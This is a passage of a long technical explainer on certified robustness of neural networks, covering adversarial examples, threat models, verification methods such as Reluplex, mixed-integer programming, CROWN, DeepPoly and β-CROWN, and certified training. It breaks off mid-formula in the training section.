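# Certified robustness of neural networks, from bound propagation and randomized smoothing to language models

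## What a robustness certificate is and why researchers wanted one

Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning research concerned with proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units, whose numerical settings, or weights, are learned from examples. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same for every input in a stated set, such as all pictures that differ from a given photograph by less than a given amount. The subject took shape around 2017, in response to a weakness researchers had found in image classifiers a few years earlier.

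### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. In the randomly chosen examples they printed, the altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every altered one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

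Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read but left accuracy at 51%. Someone who tested a classifier on randomly noisy pictures could easily miss its vulnerability to adversarial changes.

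Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can shift the total most by changing every value by exactly ε, in the direction of its weight's sign. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the total shifts by ε·m·n. For 150,000 pixel values, an average magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, though no single change is visible. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph by using an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an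 8-bit image can record.

### The property to prove

Before proving anything about attacks, a researcher has to specify which attacks count, and this specification is called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Most of this research makes the harshest assumption about knowledge, called white-box, which is that the attacker knows the network and all its weights. It usually allows the attacker to choose any input within a distance ε of the original. This set of inputs is called a norm ball, and ε is its radius.

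The distance depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 each, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 1. Turning one value from 0 to 1 also gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, but the ℓ∞ norm is now 1, a hundred times larger. A radius therefore means little unless the norm is stated. For small color pictures, a common choice is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031.

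Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to input x. The network is robust at x, within radius ε, if

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x') = f(x).

This is one case of a more general form, which says that for every input in one set, the output lies in a second set. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) uses this form for the whole subject. The form also covers a rule that a collision-avoidance network must never report "clear" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

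An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the highest. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) therefore treats verification as a search, for each rival label, for the smallest margin in the ball between the correct label's score and the rival's. If this minimum is above zero for every rival, no attack in the ball can succeed. A proven lower bound can replace the exact minimum, as long as the bound is also above zero.

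For the linear classifier described earlier, the proof takes one line. The attack shifts the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and a standard inequality rules out any larger shift, as Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. The attack therefore achieves the true worst case. In a deep network, the best attack usually finds a smaller shift than the best proof allows, and the true worst case lies somewhere between the two.

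The same gap appears in the two scores researchers use for a network. Empirical accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which a proof of robustness exists at a given radius. The network's true accuracy under the worst possible attack within that radius is at least its certified accuracy and at most its empirical accuracy, because the proof may fail on inputs where the network is safe, and a better attack may exist. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labeled inputs because a network can provably give the same wrong label to every input around a picture.

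Raghunathan and colleagues reported an early certified accuracy for an MNIST network with one hidden layer. The network mislabelled 4.2% of unaltered test digits. Their certificate showed that no attack within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 could push the error above 35%, so the network's certified accuracy was at least 65%. This guarantee covers only the fixed set of test digits, not new ones.

### Sound, complete and probabilistic

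A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property or find a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A certificate from an unsound verifier is little better evidence of robustness than a failed attack. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Each ReLU has two modes, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Its verifier was complete, and it handled networks of 300 ReLUs because in practice it avoided most of the splitting into separate modes.

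An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose to rule one out. Li and colleagues report a theorem that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

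Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic verifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. That probability comes from the verifier's random draws, so an attacker cannot raise it by choosing a particular input. Randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes the majority answer, is probabilistic. In 2020, Li and colleagues knew of no method that was both complete and probabilistic.

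### The cycle of broken defenses

Researchers pursued robustness certificates largely because ordinary testing had proved unreliable. Most early defenses against adversarial examples were empirical, meaning that researchers tested them against the attacks known at the time and reported that the attacks failed. Better attacks later broke these defenses.

The best-known episode came in early 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that vanish, point the wrong way or vary at random. The usual attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the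 pixels raises the network's error fastest. Obfuscating it makes these attacks fail but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues found ways around this. Where a defense contained a step with no usable gradient, they ran the defense as normal but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Where a defense used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defenses failed completely and one partly, all within the limits the defenders had set. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures, it had a reported accuracy of 80% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures. The new attack cut that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves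 alone. Another defense resized and padded pictures at random, and the paper proposing it had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Two of the nine defenses held up, including adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. But a reader of the nine original papers had no good way to tell which two would last.

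Better testing did not solve this problem. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they had selected. They chose these defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the field, but they reported on every defense they had chosen. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 defenses from leading venues.

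In early 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and it also gives training a better target. Adversarial training lowers the error that one attack finds, but a network can reduce that error just by making the attack less effective. A certificate gives an upper bound on the error from any attack in the threat model, so making one attack less effective is not enough to lower it. The defense by Raghunathan and colleagues was one of two with provable claims that Athalye and colleagues left out of their study.

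### The objection to norm balls

A second 2018 paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, described the aim as defenses "provably robust against all attackers in some family". The main objection to certified robustness concerns this family of attackers.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed well over fifty defense papers and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small norm ball. They could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers work under that constraint. A spammer composes an image from scratch, a pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the video heavily because viewers don't mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss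 a stop sign can knock the sign over. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues backed this with a small experiment on the strongest MNIST defense of the time, which had survived every attack within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They altered only the background pixels, by any amount, so that the digit stayed legible. Accuracy fell to 0%. The defense was empirical, but a certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered those images either.

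Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that many defenses raise the error on ordinary inputs, which helps an attacker who submits normal pictures until the network misclassifies one. Certified networks had the same problem. Raghunathan's network had a 4.2% error on MNIST, compared with 0.7% for the standard, deeper network that Athalye and colleagues used. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper, disagreed in the paper with how it weighed such errors. He argued that it also matters how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. One defense broke even when attackers were present 7.1% of the time.

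The standard reply appeared the following year in the guide by Carlini and colleagues, with Goodfellow again among the authors. They conceded that norm balls are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. But the definition is precise, so others can check whether a claim about it is wrong. They also wrote that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who have more freedom. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defenses, likewise treated robustness in a small ball as necessary but not sufficient.

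This reply is only a partial defense of certificates. A necessary condition is most informative when a model fails it, but a certificate shows that a model has passed. Gilmer and colleagues recalled that researchers first chose the norm ball as a toy problem because it was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to do so.

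The case for certificates is stronger where there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion runs, which a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching. For an aircraft controller, a proof over a well-chosen set of inputs can rule out failures in that set that testing could miss. The set doesn't have to be a norm ball. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as any measure of change together with a threshold, and norms are the most common choice of measure.

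### From 2017 to 2026

The main dates are these:

- 2017: Katz and colleagues publish Reluplex and use it to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft.
- 2018: Raghunathan and colleagues, at about the same time as Kolter and Wong, train networks and certificates together.
- 2019: Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, bring certificates to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.
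- 2020: VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers, holds its first official edition.
- July 2026: the competition's seventh edition takes place in Lisbon with eleven teams, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

There are three possible accounts of where this has led. One is that the field shrank because the problem proved too hard or too artificial. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* notes that progress on RobustBench has plateaued, though RobustBench mostly ranks empirical defenses. Another is that the work became an established specialty of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In May 2026, Manino, one of the competition's organizers, called neural network verification "a maturing field", with established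 tools and standard file formats.

Much of the research on attacks has moved to language models, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that robustness proofs can be extended to them. A norm ball made sense for images because the right answer depends on the original image, and a small change to the image should not change that answer. A language model should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input that an attacker must stay close to and no obvious set of inputs for a certificate to cover.

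## How verifiers bound a network's output and split hard cases

A verifier has to prove a fact about infinitely many inputs, so it can't run the network on each one. It can instead search through the possible modes of the network's ReLUs, or compute bounds on the output. Computing bounds is faster, but the bounds are often too loose to prove anything. The strongest current verifiers combine the two approaches.

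A very small network is enough to show how this works. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, work through a longer version of it. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. It holds because y is at most 2, which the network reaches at x1 = x2 = 1.

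### Why exact verification is hard

An exact answer is easy to compute for this network. Each ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative, so there are four combinations. The network is linear within each combination, so finding the largest y there is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Larger networks have too many combinations to check one by one, and the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues means that no fast method works for every network unless P equals NP.

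Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three statements, at least one of which must be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x acts as "not", and 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) acts as "or", because it equals 1 if any q is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause holds, so a verifier that could quickly tell whether the output can reach n would be a fast method for solving any 3-SAT puzzle. Such a method would in turn give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

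*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. A network's inputs are real numbers, but the proof's translation needs them to be 0 or 1, or very close. Katz and colleagues tried to ensure this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a tiny ε, but an input of 0.5 passes this check because it makes both terms zero. They also argued that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but they didn't show that such an input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits.

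Sälzer and Lange filled the second gap by guessing the mode of each ReLU instead of the input. Once the modes are fixed, the problem becomes a linear program. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU modes, because verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. They also proved that the problem stays hard in the worst case for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values, one of them zero.

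### Searching with Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Reluplex takes advantage of this by delaying splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to search for a counterexample, which in the small network would be an input with y above 2.5. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. Then it repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU only after that ReLU has needed five repairs.

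Each split also narrows the limits on other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, these limits often determined the modes of all the rest. When a case was contradictory, Reluplex traced the contradiction to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex could undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using eight simple problems and a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved the three that needed no splitting and timed out on the others. Harder properties took Reluplex much longer. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks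 took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex timed out on four more. For another property, Reluplex found a real counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the search to a general solver after all, but prepared the problem more carefully. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, somewhere between l and u, and output h. They add a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is not, and four constraints:

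h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces h to equal 0, and setting a to 1 forces h to equal z. In the small network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2.

If the lower limit l is above zero or the upper limit u is below it, the ReLU has only one possible mode, and the solver doesn't need the variable a. Tjeng and colleagues therefore computed rough limits first and spent more time only on neurons that were still undecided. They also computed the limits only for the ball around the given picture, not for all possible pictures. Without this restriction, the average time per digit on one network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of cases from about 2 to 650.

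Their verifier was a hundred to a thousand times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change. They also tested it on the early certified MNIST network of Raghunathan and colleagues. A strong attack had shown that the network's error under attack was at least 11.5%, and its certificate guaranteed at most 35%. The mixed-integer search found more adversarial examples and proved more inputs robust, which narrowed the range to between 14.4% and 30.8%.

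The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. But this network had been trained to be easy to certify, and it mislabelled 73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it would be of little use as a classifier.

### Intervals

Bound propagation avoids the search by computing, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, it keeps one lower and one upper number for each neuron. For a neuron that adds up its inputs xi with weights wi and a constant b, where each xi lies between li and ui, the limits are

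upper = b + Σ (max(wi, 0)·ui + min(wi, 0)·li),

lower = b + Σ (max(wi, 0)·li + min(wi, 0)·ui).

The largest sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. That puts h1 and h2 between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is valid but doesn't prove that y stays below 2.5. It is loose because interval arithmetic allows h1 and h2 to both be 2 at once, even though h1 can reach 2 only if x2 is 1 and h2 can reach 2 only if x2 is −1.

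Computing interval bounds takes little more work than running the network, and researchers also use these bounds as a training loss. But intervals are usually too loose to verify networks trained in the ordinary way, so AI² also offered more precise shapes. AI² was the first system to analyze neural networks with abstract interpretation, which proves facts about programs by computing with sets of values instead of single values. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), AI² took less than ten seconds on average to check robustness for MNIST networks with up to 18,000 hidden neurons.

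### Linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

A better method bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons, so that shared inputs can cancel. Two groups developed it at about the same time. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN, and Singh and colleagues introduced one called DeepPoly.

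The only difficult part is a ReLU whose input z may be positive or negative. For l ≤ z ≤ u, with l below zero and u above it, both methods use

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −2 and u = 2, it is ½z + 1. The mixed-integer program gives the same line if a may take any value between 0 and 1: its last two constraints become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a, and adding them gives h ≤ ½z + 1.

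Applied to the small network, this gives

y ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + 1 + ½(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. An exact linear-programming solver could not lower it further with the same limits, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the linear constraints allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, while the real network has h1 = h2 = 1.

For a deeper network, the calculation starts at the output and works backward. At each layer, an upper bound on the output replaces every neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and every neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. At the end, the output is at most c·x + d, a linear function of the input. Its maximum over a ball of radius ε around a picture x0 is

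c·x0 + d + ε‖c‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 if the ball uses the ℓp norm.

For the ℓ∞ norm, ‖c‖q is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the one-line proof for a linear classifier. Bounding a deep network is then as easy as bounding a linear one, but each undecided neuron makes the bound somewhat looser.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first use the same backward calculation to find limits for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows in proportion to m²n³. In 2018, CROWN handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also covered smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid by using tangents and chords. Later tools extended the approach to the attention layers of language models.

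Bounding the difference between two output scores can also prove more than bounding each score separately. In the longer version of the example, the network has two output scores, and DeepPoly bounds the first between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. Singh and colleagues then applied the backward calculation to the first score minus the second and found that the difference was at least 1, which proves that the first score is always higher.

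### Choosing the slopes

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen. Both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are true, and keeping both would give the tightest description. Singh and colleagues kept only one, because a neuron that depends on p undecided ReLUs could otherwise have 2ᵖ separate lower bounds. They chose the slope, 0 or 1, that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same rule, which raised the certified radius on large ReLU networks by 19% to 26% over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope.

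The smallest area doesn't always give the best final bound. Suppose the small network computed h1 − h2 instead. For h2, slopes 0 and 1 leave equal areas, and the two methods break the tie differently. DeepPoly uses slope 0 and finds that h1 − h2 is at most 2, which is exact. CROWN uses slope 1 and gets

½(x1 + x2) + 1 − (x1 − x2) = −½x1 + 1½x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

α-CROWN chooses the slopes by their effect on the final bound. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain, it treats every α as an adjustable number and improves it by gradient ascent, in small steps that each tighten the bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof. For the original property, however, tuning doesn't help. Both neurons enter y with a positive coefficient, so only the upper lines matter, and they have no free slope.

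### Splitting, and β-CROWN

When the bound is too loose, a complete verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into one case where the ReLU's input is at least zero and another where it is negative, and bounds each separately. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so it no longer loosens the bound.

For the small network, the first split is on the sign of x1 + x2:

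- If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0 and y ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + 1 ≤ 2. This case is proved.
- If x1 + x2 is at least zero, h1 equals x1 + x2 and y ≤ 1½x1 + ½x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This case needs another split, on the sign of x1 − x2.
  - If x1 − x2 is at least zero, y = 2x1 ≤ 2.
  - If x1 − x2 is negative, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

Every case now has a bound of 2, so the property is proved. The proof needed three final cases instead of four because the negative half of the first split did not need to be split again. In a large network, a good bound can remove a very large number of combinations in the same way. The order of the splits also matters, so verifiers estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound and choose the most promising one.

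A split also restricts the inputs, but bound propagation originally could not use this restriction. Suppose a verifier is working on the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and needs an upper limit for 2x2 − x1. Over the whole square the limit is 3, reached at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, but that input is outside the case. A linear-programming solver can take the condition into account, though it runs much more slowly than bound propagation.

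β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the condition to the bound itself. Since x1 − x2 is at least zero, adding any positive multiple of it can only increase the expression:

2x2 − x1 ≤ 2x2 − x1 + β(x1 − x2), for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 0 the limit is still 3, but with β = 1 the right-hand side is just x2 and the limit falls to 1, which is exact. These β's are Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to move a constraint into the quantity being optimized. β-CROWN assigns one to each split neuron, carries them through the backward calculation, and tunes them together with the α's by gradient steps. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound.

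When a case contains no inputs, large multipliers β can also push the bound as far as the verifier needs to discard the case without more splitting. If the limits on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best β's give the same bound as a linear-programming solver. β-CROWN can tune those limits too, and then it often finds a tighter bound than the solver.

### Why GPUs favoured this design

Graphics processors, or GPUs, are fast at multiplying large matrices and at doing the same calculation on many pieces of data. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, much like running or training a network. Singh and colleagues noted that the bounds of the neurons within a layer don't depend on one another, so a computer can calculate them in parallel. A GPU can also process the separate cases of a branch-and-bound search as a batch. Software for training networks also computes the gradients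 used to optimize α and β. Linear-programming solvers are harder to adapt to GPUs because they work through long chains of dependent steps.

On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. Other groups moved their methods to GPUs too. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* describes a follow-up to DeepPoly that was up to 170 times faster and could analyse networks with 967,000 neurons. The GPU version in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, though adversarially trained networks are the main exception. By 2026, ten of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list in the yearly verification competition ran on the GPU machine.

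An independent comparison supports the advantage of GPU verifiers, with some qualifications. In the doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested five CPU verifiers and three GPU verifiers, all with their default settings. Of 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems with ReLU networks, 2,364 were settled by at least one GPU verifier and 972 by at least one CPU verifier. But the GPU verifiers' answers were 2,262 counterexamples and only 102 proofs. On MNIST, the answers were mostly proofs and the GPU verifiers' lead was smaller, at 2,308 to 1,913. The CPU verifiers settled more problems for MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh units.

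König also found that no single verifier settled every problem the others could. Of the 2,308 MNIST problems that at least one GPU verifier settled, all three settled only 948. It is hard to compare the cost of GPU and CPU verifiers fairly, because a GPU is more expensive and usually works on one problem at a time, while a CPU with many cores can work on many.

### Where the cost explodes

The amount of computation a verifier needs depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The first two networks below have the same design and differ only in how they were trained.

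| Network | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs (average) | Seconds per digit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained for certification | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large, trained for certification | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |

The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the small one trained on attacks, but verifying it took a third of the time.

A larger radius widens every interval, so more ReLUs become undecided. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1. A tenfold increase in the radius made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. When the property is false, a larger radius can make the search easier, because there are more counterexamples to find. At another input, Reluplex found a counterexample at radius 0.1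 in 135 seconds.

Training can limit this growth. Tjeng and colleagues verified versions of one small MNIST network trained for radii from 0.1 to 0.4, and the average verification time stayed between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds. However, the error on ordinary digits rose from 1.9% to 26%.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons, which works well when a network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five, so halving the range of each gives 32 smaller boxes, with much tighter bounds in each. Doing the same to the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

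The difficulty of splitting an input region depends on how many directions the input can vary in, which can be few even for a picture. Rotating a picture changes only one angle, however many pixels it has. Singh and colleagues proved robustness to rotation by dividing the range of angles into short intervals and bounding the network's output on each.

### Reducing the number of cases

Much of the work since β-CROWN has tried to prove more before splitting, or to get more out of each split. One way is to add cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the linear relaxation does not. The small network satisfies

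h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.

We can check this at just the four corners of the input square, because h1 + h2 is convex and x1 + 1 is linear. The two sides are equal at every corner. The relaxation had given only the looser bound x1 + 2. With the cut, y is at most 2, and the proof needs no split. The cut works because it limits h1 and h2 together, while the ReLU lines limit each neuron on its own. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS bring cutting planes into bound propagation, and α,β-CROWN, the tool built around β-CROWN, uses both to tighten its bounds. In a large network, the hard part is finding useful cuts among the many possible ones.

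Clip-and-Verify, which the same team added in 2025, discards parts of the problem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the limits on hidden neurons. A simple version of this idea also proves the example without a split. The first linear bound was y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only if x1 is above 0.5. This rules out three quarters of the input square. In the remaining part, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of between −2 and 2. The upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

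y ≤ 0.8(x1 + x2) + 0.4 + 0.8(x1 − x2) + 0.4 = 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

Clip-and-Verify's developers report, in a paper by Kaulen and colleagues, that it cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable. The saving may be different on image classifiers.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from SAT solvers, programs that solve logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. It treats whether each ReLU is active or inactive as a true-or-false choice. A separate part of the program computes bounds to find combinations of choices that cannot lead to a counterexample, and NeuralSAT records a new clause that rules out each one for the rest of the search. For example, if it shows that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 17 both active, the clause "3 or 17 is inactive"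 applies in every later case. Plain branch and bound might have to prove the same fact again in thousands of cases. Reluplex already used contradictions to undo several splits at once, and clause learning also keeps the reason for each contradiction for later use. NeuralSAT's developers say that, unlike many other verifiers, it needs no tuning for individual problems.

For very large networks, a verifier may run out of memory before it runs out of time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CoVeNN, which divides one verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones and gives each to an existing verifier. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a proof about one part of a system relies on an assumption about another part, and that assumption must be proved separately. For the small network, the assumption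 might be that h1 and h2 are each at most 2. This is easy to prove, but it only gives y ≤ 4. The stronger assumption that h1 + h2 is at most 2.5 would be enough. CoVeNN therefore refines its assumptions step by step to keep the smaller problems accurate enough.

In a test on 7 networks with 140 properties, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing verifiers. Since it verified at most 140, the others verified about 20 at most. Most of the test problems were therefore too hard for the other tools, and CoVeNN's advantage would be smaller on problems they can already solve.

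## Training networks so that they can be certified

How a network is trained matters at least as much as the choice of verifier. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first, trained on attacked images, had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 88.2%, and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. But a branch-and-bound verifier given ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The second network, trained for certification, had a lower clean accuracy of 81.6%, and 70.7% under attack, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. At a radius of 8/255, the verifier certified none for the network trained on attacks.

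The attack-trained network may well be robust on most of the pictures where AutoAttack failed, but the verifier ran out of time before determining this. Adversarial training corrects the network's output at the attacked points but does little to tighten the bounds on its hidden neurons. Many ReLUs therefore cannot be classified as active or inactive, as in the MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues, and each one loosens the output bound or forces another split.

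### A loss computed from bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make a network robust, researchers would ideally minimize the highest loss anywhere in the ball around each training picture. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so they use a substitute that takes less computation.

Write m_j for the correct label's margin over a rival label j. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is then

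loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)),

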